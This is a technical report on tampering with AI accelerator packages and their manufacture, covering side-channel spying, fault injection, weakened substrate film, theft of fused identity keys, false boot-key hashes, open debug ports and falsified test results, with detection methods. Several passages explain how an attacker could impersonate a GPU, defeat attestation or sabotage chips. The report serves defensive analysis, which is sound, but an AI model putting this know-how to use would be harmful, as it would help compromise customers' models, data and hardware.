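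A part connected only to the power supply could measure changes in the processor's current. Such indirect evidence of a computation is called a side channel. Maia and Xiao (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, held a $3 magnetic sensor against a GPU's power cable and worked out the structure of the neural network it was running, including the order and settings of its layers, but did not recover the weights.

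A spy could also recover a model's weights, but with much more effort. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports recovering weights from a small GPU for edge devices by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. *Kraken* (2026) extends the method to tensor cores, the GPU circuits that do most AI arithmetic, and includes an exploratory test on a large language model, with measurements taken from further away. The size of modern models is a serious obstacle. At 1,000 weights per second, a generous rate chosen for illustration, recovering a model with a trillion weights would take about 32 years.

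A secret key is a far smaller target. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) simulated one chip stealing a key from its neighbour in the same package. The victim combined an 8-bit key with each of the 256 possible inputs while the researchers recorded its supply current. For each of the 256 possible keys, they predicted how many bits of each result would be 1, and the predictions that best matched the current revealed the key. They then modelled a second chip 20 µm away, with a metal plate 50 µm wide facing the victim's supply line. After a simple mathematical correction, the faint signal on the plate also revealed the key.

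The target in Di Natale and colleagues' study was a tiny circuit in an old 130 nm process, with nothing else running. An accelerator has billions of transistors and draws thousands of amperes, and a real key is at least 16 times as long as the one in the study. The study also left out decoupling capacitors, which smooth out the variations the attack depends on. Di Natale and colleagues warn that their results prove only that some signal leaks. A false capacitor would have one advantage over their metal plate, because it would connect directly to the supply line.

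Distance from the processor also matters. Vashistha and colleagues write that a malicious chip inside a package can pick up its neighbours' power, heat and radio emissions far more sensitively than equipment outside. This applies to a part directly under the die, but less to one near the edge of a 100 mm substrate.

### What a buried part could disturb

Disturbing a chip takes less knowledge than spying on it. When the supply voltage briefly drops, transistors switch more slowly and some results arrive too late, so the chip stores a wrong value. Security researchers call deliberately causing such errors fault injection. Vashistha and colleagues list the power and clock networks inside a package among the places where it could happen.

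A malicious regulator in the substrate, like one in the interposer, could crash the chip at a chosen time or after a set number of hours. Using a voltage drop to get past a security check would be much harder, because the drop would have to occur within the right few nanoseconds of the chip's start-up. A passive capacitor could do neither, but if it failed early, the chip would become less stable under heavy load, and engineers would probably blame an ordinary defect.

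Nobody appears to have published a working example of a malicious part inside a substrate. The nearest research concerns circuit boards, which have the same basic structure on a larger scale. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) classifies malicious circuits for boards and describes a set that the researchers built and measured. Malicious components are easier to add to a board than to a substrate, and easier to find there. They also tend to be detectable because they draw power, which changes the electrical behaviour of the supply network, as *PDNPulse* (2022) explains.

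### Why the film is different

*ABF Remains a Critical Failure Point for IC Packaging Supply Chain* (Fleischer, 2024) describes Ajinomoto's insulating film as a mixture of epoxy resin and inorganic filler. The film leaves the factory as a uniform sheet. The substrate maker later decides where to drill holes and plate copper, so the film maker cannot place anything in line with a particular wire. A tiny chip hidden in the film would end up in a random position with no power or connections, so the film could not be used for spying.

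A tampered film could make chips fail, because the film has to insulate the copper, stick to it and keep its shape through years of heating and cooling. Three kinds of failure matter most.

Resin absorbs a little water from the air. In the soldering oven the water turns to vapour, which can force the layers apart. A film that absorbed too much water, or stuck less firmly, would separate more easily. Manufacturers have little adhesion to spare, because smooth copper carries fast signals with less loss but film sticks to it less well.

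**Conductive filaments.** If water and impurities collect between two copper lines at different voltages, copper can dissolve from one and form a thin thread that grows towards the other. The thread causes a short circuit when it crosses the gap, which is only about 12 µm wide in current substrates. In the core, threads can follow the surfaces of the glass fibres. The film has no glass cloth, so threads there are more likely to follow a poorly bonded boundary. An accelerator that runs hot all day stays fairly dry, which slows this process.

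Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree of warming, and an organic substrate by roughly 15. If a module warms by 60 °C, the substrate expands about 18 µm more than the silicon between the centre and an edge 25 mm away (25 mm × 12 × 10⁻⁶ × 60). The solder bumps and the resin around them have to absorb that difference every time the chip heats up. Film that expanded too much would fatigue the joints sooner. The problem is worse in larger packages, and Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in a 240 mm square sample that Intel exhibited, with no sabotage involved.

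### Two accidents with bad materials

In July 2008 NVIDIA announced that some of its notebook graphics chips and chipsets were failing in use at higher than normal rates. It blamed a "weak die/packaging material set" and expected to pay $150 million to $200 million for repairs and replacements. The company recorded a charge of $196 million that quarter and still had not found the root cause, according to a filing quoted by DVHardware. The total cost eventually reached $475.9 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's GPU Material Defect Cost $475.9 Million*.

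Nvidia launched some of the affected chips in spring 2007 and told the public about the problem more than a year later. The chips had gone through normal production testing, but a short factory test cannot fully reproduce a year of heating and cooling as a laptop is switched on and off. The failures appeared only in certain notebook models, which suggests that the heat and design of the machine mattered as well as the materials.

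TSMC's accident happened in a wafer fab rather than a packaging plant. A supplier delivered a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, that contained an ingredient that had been treated incorrectly. TSMC (2019) said the ingredient had created a foreign polymer that harmed wafers at its Fab 14B. Incoming checks missed it, and TSMC noticed only when the share of good chips fell. AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* mentions media reports of 10,000 to 30,000 ruined wafers, a figure TSMC never confirmed.

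The incident cut TSMC's revenue by about $550 million in the first quarter of 2019, but the company expected to make that up in the second. The lasting loss was NT$3.4 billion (about $110 million), according to TSMC's annual report, more than the NT$2.6 billion lost to the computer virus of 2018. The report dates the discovery to 19 January 2019 but does not give the date when the factory began using the batch. Wafers of that type spend two or three months in production, so the problem probably went unnoticed for between a few weeks and a few months.

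TSMC's bad material caused damage that a factory could measure, so few if any customers had to find it themselves. Nvidia's material passed testing but was too weak to last. A saboteur would want a defect like Nvidia's, though that one was accidental.

### How sabotage would differ from an accident

A saboteur who knew the factory's tests could choose a change that those tests were unlikely to catch. Vashistha and colleagues warn that someone could alter packaging materials so that chips fail after deployment. They add that the most thorough inspections destroy the part, so manufacturers apply them only to random samples. Random sampling is still quite a good defence against altered film, because an altered batch affects every substrate made from it.

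The saboteur's main problem would be timing, because the chips would fail at different times. Suppose altered film gave accelerators a typical life of three years, with about two-thirds lasting between one and a half and six years. In a cluster of 10,000, the film would cause about 50 failures in the first six months and about 560 in the first year. The operator could send back many failed chips long before half the cluster stopped working, and laboratories would find the same damage in each. Making all the chips fail together would require an active part with a timer.

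Accidents also end sooner than sabotage. Once TSMC found the bad photoresist, it stopped using it, and the supplier had no reason to send more. A saboteur whose change was discovered could make a different one, although each new change would give investigators another chance to connect the cases. Replacing the failed accelerators would be slow either way, because high-end substrates are already scarce.

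### Substrate makers compared with the film maker

| Possible aim | Substrate maker | Film maker |
|---|---|---|
| Target one accelerator model | Yes, because each model has its own wiring pattern | Only if a grade of film goes into few products |
| Copy data | Only with an active part from a silicon fab | No |
| Disturb a chip at a chosen time | Only with an active part, such as a regulator | No |
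| Cause early failure | Yes, in its own substrates | Yes, in several makers' substrates at once |
| Evidence left behind | Wiring or parts that differ from the design; weak materials | Film with the wrong composition |

The substrate maker is a greater concern than the film maker. It can do nearly everything the film maker can, since it stores, cures and roughens the film and could weaken a product at any of those steps. It can also choose its target and change the wiring. Its advantage over the film maker will grow as substrates gain regulators and memory bridges.

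There is a good argument for ranking the film above the substrate. Early failure is the only form of tampering in the table that needs no help from a silicon fab, so perhaps breadth should count for more than versatility. Ajinomoto dominates the supply of film, and one altered grade could reach Ibiden, Unimicron and their competitors together, leaving buyers with no unaffected second source. A chip designer can check a substrate's wiring against its own drawings, but it does not own the recipe for the film. An altered batch could also pass for an honest mistake. Because large AI substrates use so much film, altering a high-end grade might harm AI hardware more than any other product.

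That argument is convincing for an attacker who wants to damage the whole industry and doesn't mind who else suffers. Even then, the tampering would be harder to keep secret because the film maker supplies several competing substrate makers, any of which might notice a change in its yields. A government that controlled the film maker could also do much of the same damage by stopping deliveries. For spying, or for harming one company's accelerators while sparing others, the substrate maker remains the more useful accomplice.

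## What the final-test stage can change in a chip

Altering an interposer or a substrate takes a physical part and a way to get it into the package. Tampering at final test needs neither, because the factory's own equipment can already read and change the chip's internal state, load software, write fuses and determine whether the unit ships. An attacker could compromise a chip by writing a few wrong bits to its fuses, or steal a key by copying it to a file.

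### Access that only the factory should have

Much of this access goes through JTAG (Joint Test Action Group), a standard debug port. Engineers can use it to halt a processor, read its memory and load programs. The scan chains used at wafer test reach further, into most of the chip's logic. Factories need this access to find faults, but in a data centre it would expose a customer's model and keys.

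Designers therefore divide a chip's life into states, which the chip records in fuses. Each state opens or closes part of the access. The factory has to provision each chip with its identity, secret keys and certificate before the last of that access is closed.

The most detailed public account for data-centre chips concerns Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, which is a small block of circuitry that holds the chip's secrets and checks the first software to run. Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server products, according to CHIPS Alliance (2024), which maintains it. Nvidia contributed to the specification, but the H100 uses Nvidia's own design.

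### Caliptra's sequence from raw chip to product

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the states and what the tester writes in each. A chip can only move forward through them, because it records its state in a fuse counter that never goes down.

| State | Debug and test access | Written in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Only the lifecycle controller, which changes the state | Nothing |
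| TestUnlocked | Full | Tokens for later changes of state |
| TestLocked | Lifecycle controller only | Nothing |
| Manuf (manufacturing) | Limited; wider after a separate unlock | Device secret, boot-key hashes, public keys for later debugging |
| Prod (production) | Lifecycle controller only; wider after a signed request | The owner's own secrets, cancelled keys |
| ProdEnd | Lifecycle controller only | Same as Prod |
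| RMA (returned for repair) | Full | Nothing further |
| Scrap | Lifecycle controller only | The chip erases its secrets |

*Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes a new chip, which starts in the raw state, as a brick. To activate it, the tester sends a token, a kind of password. This first token is part of the circuit design, so it is the same in every chip of that design. The tester then runs wafer-level tests and writes the other tokens into fuses. If the chip must be shipped to another site, the tester can lock it first, and the next site can unlock it with one of those tokens.

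After more tests, the tester moves the chip to the manufacturing state and writes the most sensitive fuses, which hold the boot-key hashes and the device secret. The boot-key hashes are 48-byte fingerprints of public keys. Once they are written, the chip will run only firmware signed with a matching private key. The device secret is a random 512-bit number from which Caliptra derives the chip's permanent identity key.

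The chip then produces a certificate request containing the public half of its identity key, and attaches an authentication code that only someone with the right key can compute. The tester passes both to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that stores signing keys. The HSM checks the code and signs the certificate, and the tester moves the chip to production.

The guide is inconsistent about debug access in the manufacturing state. Its text says that access opens again, but its table shows the ports to the main processors as closed until a further unlock. The difference matters because the tester writes the device secret while the chip is in this state. The table is probably more reliable than the text, and Trippel and colleagues give the same one.

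CHIPS Alliance describes the sequence as if it all took place at final test, but it allows companies to carry it out at any stage and requires none of it. One company could write the secret while the die is still on the wafer, and another could wait until the chip reaches a secure building of its own, so the presence of Caliptra in a chip does not show who handled its secret. The specification also does not cover factory security or the work done at OSATs.

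Trippel and colleagues describe three arrangements for writing a chip's secret and signing its certificate. A cloud company that designs its own chips can do both itself. When a vendor builds chips for one owner, the vendor writes the secret and the owner signs the certificate when the chip arrives. For chips sold on the open market, the vendor does both. The second arrangement keeps the signing key away from the factory, but in all three the certificate request leaves the chip through the tester.

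### Secrets from outside the chip and from inside

Caliptra allows a device secret to come from either equipment outside the chip or the chip's own random number generator. If outside equipment supplies the secret, anyone who handles it on its way to the fuses could keep a copy. If the chip generates it, the tester only sends the request to start and doesn't need access to the secret. Caliptra then confirms that the chip is in the manufacturing state, generates the 512 bits, passes them to the fuse controller and reports that it has finished.

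Generating the secret inside the chip moves some of the trust back to the wafer fab and the designer. A faulty or sabotaged random number generator could produce guessable secrets. An auditor cannot check for this by reading the fuses, because the chip hides them from everyone. Outsiders can best check indirectly, by looking for two chips that produce the same public key, which would mean something has gone wrong.

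Caliptra partly protects secrets that come from outside the chip. The fuses hold a scrambled version, which the chip unscrambles at start-up with a key built into its hardware, so a tester that copied the scrambled number would not have the real secret. But a whole class of chips shares that hardware key, so one leak from the design files would weaken the protection for all of them.

A tamperer might not need the real secret. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone could write the same scrambled value into several chips, which would then share one identity. It also warns that in version 1.0 of Caliptra, someone between the chip and the HSM could submit a false certificate request and obtain a genuine certificate for their own key. Version 2.0 added the authentication code to prevent this, but the code helps only while the key behind it stays secret.

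### OpenTitan's assumptions about the factory

OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips and the origin of Caliptra's lifecycle controller, places less trust in manufacturing. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* does not trust the wafer foundry or the OSAT to keep secrets. On the factory floor, it entrusts secrets only to the chip and to a provisioning appliance, a server with an HSM attached. The appliance runs only signed software and gets its own secrets in encrypted form from a cloud service.

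The appliance must distinguish a real chip from a computer imitating one. In OpenTitan's *Provisioning System*, the appliance issues a 256-bit wafer authentication secret at wafer test, and the tester passes it to the chip. At final test, the chip authenticates its messages with a key derived from that secret. The OSAT's tester can relay the messages but cannot forge them without the secret.

The order of the steps adds protection because the tester moves the chip to its production state, which closes the debug and test ports, before provisioning of the device's secrets begins. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* specifies that the hardware must block storage of certain root secrets while the test ports are open.

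OpenTitan also offers two sources for the secrets. With injection, the chip creates a temporary key pair and sends out the public key. The appliance generates the device secrets and encrypts them so that only that chip can read them. With self-generation, the chip makes its own secrets and exports only the public half of its identity key. The appliance then signs a certificate for that public key.

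| Failure | With injected secrets | With self-generated secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The OSAT can read secrets that pass through it | It can copy every chip's secrets | The secrets stay in the chip |
| An intruder controls the appliance | The intruder can copy secrets and certify false chips | The intruder can certify false chips, but genuine secrets stay in the chip |
| The fab and the OSAT collude | The OSAT can pose as a chip and receive secrets meant for it | The OSAT can get a certificate for a key of its own |

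OpenTitan assumes that the fab and the OSAT do not collude against this check. It mentions that the designers considered mitigations but does not describe them. The assumption is reasonable when TSMC tests the wafers and an unrelated company tests the packages. It is much weaker when one company does both, because that company could defeat the check alone. ASE, for example, is moving towards doing both. A designer that relies on OpenTitan's scheme should give the two jobs to different companies or do one of them itself.

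An HSM prevents a dishonest factory from extracting the signing key, but the factory still chooses which chips to connect. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) considers a test facility that reads a chip's identifier as the chip registers and uses it to register a counterfeit.

The paper's remedy is to put each chip physically inside an HSM when it first powers up, so the two can agree on a key without the tester between them. An accelerator factory would have to pass every package through one more machine.

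### Nvidia's identity key

Each H100 has its own private identity key. Nertney writes that Nvidia burns this key into the GPU's fuses, keeps the public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing. That is the right policy, but the description leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge it.

The mention of copies suggests that equipment outside the GPU generates or handles the keys, since a key that never left the chip would have no copies to destroy. The phrase may also be a loose description of some other process. Nertney does not specify whether the step happens at wafer test, at final test or later, which company performs it, how that company destroys the copies, or who checks the result.

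Nvidia's documents on its networking products suggest that it signs some device certificates close to its production lines. For the security chips in its switch trays, Nvidia describes a certificate authority at the "provisioning facility" that certifies devices directly, with several instances for each manufacturing facility. For the ConnectX-9 network chip, Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the device certificate is written during manufacturing. Nvidia may handle GPUs differently, although Gu and colleagues found that an authority called the NVIDIA Provisioner CA signs GPU certificates.

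An identity key of this type is 384 bits (48 bytes) long, so the keys of a million GPUs would fit in 48 MB. Copying keys during provisioning would be much more efficient than using a circuit that has to leak data for weeks from inside a package.

A stolen identity key would let someone impersonate its GPU. During attestation, the GPU signs a report on its firmware with a temporary attestation key, which it certifies with its identity key. With a copy of the identity key, an impostor could sign a false report that lists approved firmware. The customer's software would then set up an encrypted session with the impostor and might send it a model, users' prompts or the key to an encrypted file.

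The impostor would have to control the server or the connection to it, so a copied key is most useful to a dishonest data-centre operator or someone who has hacked one, the people confidential computing is meant to keep out. The key would not decrypt traffic recorded earlier, because the customer and the GPU agree on fresh keys for each session. Nor could the thief use it to sign new firmware, which takes a different key. Stealing the Provisioner CA's signing key would be far worse, since the thief could then create identities for any number of GPUs that don't exist.

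Nvidia can revoke a stolen identity, but only after it learns of the theft. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports in real time whether a device's certificate is still valid, and the customer's software queries it during attestation. Sites with no internet connection can check certificates locally, though Nertney warns that their revocation data may be out of date. Revoking the certificate of a whole provisioning authority would also invalidate the certificates it had issued to legitimate GPUs.

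Caliptra has a remedy for cases where someone has stolen a chip's device secret unnoticed. The buyer can have the chip write up to 32 bytes of new random data into spare fuses, which gives it a second identity that a thief with the old secret cannot derive. The buyer then accepts only the new identity. A thief could still interfere when the buyer first registers the chip, because the old identity is then the main evidence that the new one is genuine. CHIPS Alliance therefore advises buyers not to rely on the old identity alone. The spare fuses are also limited in number, and the method does not protect against someone who reads them later, for example while the chip is away for repair.

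Chip identity may soon matter for export controls as well. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data-centre GPUs to prove the GPUs' location with a tool called Fleet Intelligence, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The public reports don't make clear whether these checks depend on the fused key. If they do, a copied key could help a GPU appear to be somewhere else.

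### The theft of SIM-card keys

The best-known precedent involves SIM cards. The card maker writes a secret key into each card during production and sends the mobile operator a copy. The phone and the network use this key to authenticate the subscriber and encrypt calls.

In February 2015 The Intercept reported that the American and British spy agencies NSA and GCHQ had hacked Gemalto, the world's largest SIM-card maker, in 2010 and 2011 and stolen encryption keys (Mok, 2015, *Gemalto hacking shows that NSA and GCHQ are not shy*). The report relied on documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden, including a secret 2010 GCHQ document that Statewatch's *NSA-GCHQ* also mentions.

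Six days later, Gemalto (2015) accepted that such an operation "probably happened" but disputed its extent. It had detected two sophisticated intrusions in 2010. In one, somebody tried to spy on the office network at a French site. In the other, somebody sent a mobile operator fake Gemalto emails with malicious attachments. Gemalto said the intruders had reached only its office networks, which did not hold SIM keys, and that a massive theft was therefore impossible.

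Gemalto also found errors in the documents. It had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators listed, including a Somali carrier from which the spies had reportedly taken 300,000 keys. By its reading, only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one list, about 2%, came from SIM suppliers. It added that stolen keys would expose calls only on older 2G networks, and that most 2G cards in the countries concerned were prepaid and lasted three to six months.

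Gemalto had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion and had spent less than a week investigating events more than four years old, so its failure to find a deeper intrusion is weak evidence that there was none. Its point about the four operators is stronger, because those companies could contradict it. But if the keys did not come from Gemalto, they may have come from another supplier or the operators, which would make little difference to a subscriber.

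In both accounts, the spies wanted keys and did not need to alter any cards. Gemalto says they tried to intercept the keys as they were sent between suppliers and operators. It had introduced a secure transfer system before 2010, but some operators and suppliers had chosen not to use one. Inspecting the cards would not have revealed this weakness, because it was in the file transfer.

A mobile operator needs a copy of each SIM key, but a customer who attests a GPU needs only the public key, so Nvidia can destroy every copy of the private key outside the chip. Thieves therefore have less time to steal a GPU key than a SIM key, but a stolen GPU key stays useful for longer because an accelerator stays in use for years.

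### Debug access left open

A dishonest tester could ship a chip without locking its debug port. Anyone who could reach the port afterwards might read data inside the processor, which the encryption on its external links does not protect. Nertney notes that the H100 disables JTAG, a standard debug interface, in confidential mode, but many customers do not use that mode.

A chip left in the wrong state is fairly easy to discover. In Caliptra, anyone connected to the port can reach the lifecycle controller, and the chip includes its debug state in the certificates it produces. A buyer who checks those certificates would notice a chip left open for debugging. The safeguard fails if the buyer does not check, or if someone has copied the device secret and can produce a certificate showing the chip as closed.

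The keys that authorise later debugging are harder to judge. Caliptra lets a vendor reopen a production chip to investigate a fault, with up to eight levels of access, if the request has a valid signature. During manufacturing, the tester writes the public keys used to check those signatures. If one were false, the chip would look locked, but anyone with the matching private key could reopen it. The designer can guard against this by reading the public-key fuses back on its own equipment.

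OpenTitan avoids the problem by allowing no temporary debug unlock in production, on the grounds that an outsider could use one to take over the chip without its processor detecting it. Engineers can regain debug access to a faulty chip only by moving it permanently to the repair state. That takes a token unique to the chip, and the tester does not keep a readable copy. The chip also derives its keys partly from its current state, so data that its owner encrypted earlier stays unreadable after the move. The drawback is that engineers can't examine a chip in working condition and then return it to service.

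### Wrong boot keys

An HSM helps less with boot keys, because the key hashes stored in the fuses are not secret. The risk is that the tester writes the wrong hashes. A chip that holds the hash of a tamperer's key would accept the tamperer's firmware as genuine and run it before almost everything else. In OpenTitan's flow, the tester loads software through the debug port at final test, and that software writes the boot keys.

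If a tamperer replaced the designer's hash, the chip would reject the designer's firmware and fail the next test. Adding an extra hash would be less obvious. Caliptra has room for 16 vendor hashes, so the designer has to check every slot, including the unused ones.

Other settings need the same care. CHIPS Alliance lists a single bit that turns off the check on firmware versions. With that bit set, the chip would accept an old version that has known flaws but a genuine signature.

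Attestation is a second defence. Caliptra's start-up code, which nobody can change after the die leaves the fab, measures the first firmware it loads and puts the result in a certificate, so foreign firmware would show up there even if the fuses allowed it to run. According to Gu and colleagues, some Nvidia systems also have a separate microcontroller that checks the GPU's first firmware. A wrong fuse in the GPU would not change the result of that check. Customers benefit from these checks only if they request the attestation report.

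Factories lock groups of fuses after writing them, which stops anyone from changing them later. If someone tampered with the values before the lock was applied, the lock also prevents anyone from correcting them. A designer that finds a wrong value in a locked group usually has to scrap the chip, and by then the processor, memory and package have been paid for.

### Rejected parts sold as good

A company that runs final tests could profit by falsifying the results. It could report working chips as failures and sell them privately, or pass faulty chips to improve its apparent yield. It could also write the settings of a faster grade into a slower chip. Falsely failing 0.5% of 100,000 accelerators would give it 500 to sell, worth $10 million to $20 million at the $20,000 to $40,000 per module quoted earlier.

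Giving each die an identity makes it harder to sell good chips after falsely rejecting them. In OpenTitan's flow, each die gets an identifier at wafer test, the package tester records that identifier with its results, and the appliance sends the certificates to a registry. The designer can compare the registered certificates with the dies that went in. A chip sold after a false rejection would have no valid certificate and fail attestation, though it might work well enough for a buyer who does not check.

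The comparison does not help when the tester passes a bad part, because that part receives a genuine certificate. A chip may also get its certificate at final test and then fail the system-level test, so the designer has to revoke the certificates of those chips. Moving a rejected chip to the scrap state disables it permanently, but the suspected factory usually has to do this itself.

### Altered test programs

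A test program controls the order of the tests, the pass limits and the data written to the fuses. Anyone who changed it could cause any of the harms above in every unit without the operators knowing. Such software can also come from outside the factory, from suppliers such as Advantest, which has had an intrusion.

An OpenTitan chip checks the signature on the software that personalises it, and its permanent code provides no way to turn the check off. This check does not cover the tester's own program. A factory can report that it ran the approved version of that program, but the designer has to trust the report.

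An independent retest can show whether the limits have changed. Suppose an altered program skips a test that normally rejects 2% of units. If the designer retests 200 units elsewhere, the chance of finding at least one that should have failed is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If the program changes a fuse in only one unit in 10,000, the same sample has about a 2% chance of including an altered unit. However, the designer can read most settings electronically, so it is practical to check every unit for wrong fuses, except secret ones.

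Measuring power use is another check that does not depend on the packager's results. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, published in January 2026, describes a method in which the buyer runs a standard task on each chip at a facility the buyer controls and looks for unusual power use. The paper concerns microcontrollers, which are much simpler than accelerators. According to the paper, the method can miss changes that do not measurably affect power. An extra boot-key hash or a copied secret would be among them.

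Governments might want stronger controls over chips made under an international agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes background checks on factory staff, random selection of chips for deeper testing and random routing of chips between test facilities. With random routing, an attacker who had altered certain batches at the fab could not count on those batches reaching a complicit tester. It would not stop a test site from tampering with whatever chips it receives, and it requires several sites that can test the same accelerator.

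## How a tampered package could be detected

A chip designer can retest an accelerator and read back most of its fuses, but neither check is likely to expose a hidden part that stays inactive. Finding one usually requires physically examining the hardware, using methods that range from scans that take seconds to teardowns that take weeks. The most detailed methods destroy the package.

### Why ordinary tests miss additions

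Production tests are good at finding broken or missing parts. An extra circuit that leaves every result unchanged will pass, because the test patterns cover only the circuit the designer drew. Similarly, continuity probing on an interposer finds cuts and short circuits in the intended wires but does not search for added wires.

A tester is also unlikely to set off a trojan's trigger by chance. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, trying all 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible values at a billion per second would take 585 years. Xi and colleagues warn that a tamperer can design a component specifically to pass standard electrical tests.

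Tests help when an addition changes something the tester measures, such as the top speed of a memory link or the current an idle chip draws, but the effect of a small addition can fall within the normal variation between units.

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* sorts the alternative detection methods into physical inspection, checks on the design, sensors built into the chip, and statistical screening of electrical measurements. Checks on the design happen before packaging, so they cannot catch a change made during it. The remaining options are imaging and electrical measurement. The times in the table for laboratory X-rays, infrared and pulse reflection are rough.

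| Method | Finest detail | Time | Does the package survive? | Could reveal | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray tomography, production line | About 7 µm | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Extra or missing parts | Fine wiring, transistors |
| X-ray tomography, laboratory | 0.3–1 µm | Hours | Usually | Altered substrate wiring | Most bridge and silicon interposer wiring, transistors |
| X-ray ptychography | Down to 4 nm | Too long for a whole package | No | Wiring and transistors in a tiny area | Anything outside that area |
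| Acoustic microscopy | Several µm | Minutes | Usually | Gaps and separated layers | Wiring, deep layers |
| Infrared imaging | About 0.5 µm | Minutes to hours | Yes, for a bare part | Transistors in a passive interposer or bridge | Anything behind metal |
| Pulse reflection | Just under 1 mm | About a second per wire | Yes | Cuts, detours and large taps in the substrate | Small taps, wires between dies |
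| Power-network impedance | No image | Milliseconds to seconds | Yes | Units that differ from a reference | Tiny changes, changes that the reference shares |
| Teardown with electron microscopy | A few nm | Weeks or more | No | Wiring and transistors in every layer | Circuits that look alike |

### X-rays

X-ray tomography combines X-ray images of the package, taken from many angles, into a three-dimensional image. Copper and solder absorb far more of the beam than resin or silicon, so they stand out. The package normally survives, although Xi and colleagues note that the beam can corrupt data in storage chips.

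Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, scanned Nvidia's Tesla P100, an older GPU in a CoWoS package. At a resolution of 0.7 µm, the scan showed the bumps and the vertical connections through the interposer. It did not resolve the wiring layers just beneath the microbumps, where a tap on the memory traffic would probably sit. The dense solder in the large C4 bumps also distorted the image around them.

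A defect is usually smaller than the part it affects, so Yahyaei and colleagues recommend that features be at least two to three times as large as the resolution. For a resolution of 0.7 µm, that is 1.4 to 2.1 µm. Substrate lines, at 5 to 10 µm, are well above this, and the 2 µm lines of a polymer interposer are borderline. The lines in silicon interposers and bridges, at 0.4 to 0.8 µm, are too fine.

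Resolution is much worse on a production line. A large package needs room to rotate, so the X-ray source has to be further away. Yahyaei and colleagues simulated a source 15 cm from the package and calculated a resolution of about 7 µm. By their rule, an inspector could rely only on features of at least 14 to 21 µm, roughly the size of a microbump. Such a machine could find an unexpected chip in a substrate, but not a fake capacitor with the right outline.

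Scanning every unit requires a fast scan. Yahyaei and colleagues mention car electronics, where some products need full inspection of about a million units a year, which would give one machine running nonstop 32 seconds per unit. They suggest designing packages with wider spacing so that X-rays can resolve more, but accelerator designers are unlikely to give up the interposer's dense wiring.

Finer X-ray images are possible for very small samples. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, give the resolution of commercial machines as 300 nm to 1 µm and describe a machine with finer resolution at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They thinned a chip until only six wiring layers and 8.6 µm of silicon remained, then coated its back with platinum. An electron beam striking the platinum produced X-rays about 10 µm from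 the wiring. The team imaged wires 160 nm wide with a resolution of 75 to 80 nm.

That scan covered an area of about 25 by 10 µm and took just over ten hours, compared with 240 hours using the previous detector. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that less than two hours would have been enough. Even at two hours for each area of that size, scanning a 2,700 mm² interposer on one machine would take about 2,500 years.

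The sharpest X-ray images come from ptychography. A machine moves a narrow, laser-like X-ray beam across the sample in overlapping spots and records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each one. A computer then works out the structure that would produce those patterns. The best beams come from large particle accelerators called synchrotrons, where researchers have reached a resolution of 4 nm.

*BeST* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on a commercial microcontroller with 40 nm circuits, at the DESY research centre in Hamburg. The researchers exposed the die, thinned it from the back and scanned a small region in a grid of 2,116 points with a beam about 0.8 µm wide. Ptychography could show what a suspicious spot on a bridge contains, but it is no use for finding the spot, and the preparation would destroy the package.

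### Sound, infrared light and reflected pulses

An acoustic microscope sends ultrasound into the package and records the echoes from boundaries between materials. According to Xi and colleagues, it can show details several micrometres across and scan a chip a few centimetres wide in minutes. The package has to sit in liquid, which might damage it, and the high frequencies needed for fine detail do not reach far below the surface.

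Air gaps reflect sound strongly, so acoustic inspection is better at detecting sabotage than spying. It could reveal resin that failed to fill the space under a die, or substrate layers that have started to separate. It would not detect a weak film that has yet to come loose.

Infrared light passes through silicon, so an inspector can look through the back of a bare interposer or bridge and see metal and transistors, although details smaller than about half a micrometre blur together. That may be sharp enough to check a passive part, because any patch of circuitry in silicon that should be blank is suspicious, even if the inspector cannot identify individual transistors.

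Once the packager has attached the processor dies, their metal wiring blocks the view of the interposer from above, and the bumps and substrate block it from below. An independent inspector would therefore have to examine the interposer before assembly, but a dishonest packager could still swap it after the inspection.

Infrared can also help identify materials, because each resin absorbs its own set of wavelengths. Xi and colleagues note that portable near-infrared instruments are cheap, but the signals from mixed materials overlap. Longer infrared wavelengths carry more information, but rough surfaces and the silica filler in the resin scatter them. An inspector might recognise the wrong moulding resin this way, but would struggle to find a small change in insulating film buried between layers of copper.

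Pulse reflection, or time-domain reflectometry, examines one wire at a time. An instrument sends a sharp voltage step into the wire and records the echoes. A break, a change in width or an extra component produces an echo, and the echo's delay shows how far along the wire its source is.

A signal covers about 0.16 mm of substrate wiring per picosecond. With a step that rises in 10 picoseconds, two features need to be about 0.8 mm apart to give separate echoes (0.16 × 10 ÷ 2). As a rule of thumb, an added component reflects a share of the step equal to Z₀C/2t, where Z₀ is the wire's impedance, C the added capacitance and t the rise time. On a 50-ohm wire, a buried chip that adds 50 femtofarads would reflect 12.5% of the step. A single transistor that adds one femtofarad would reflect 0.25%, less than the echoes that ordinary variation in line width can cause.

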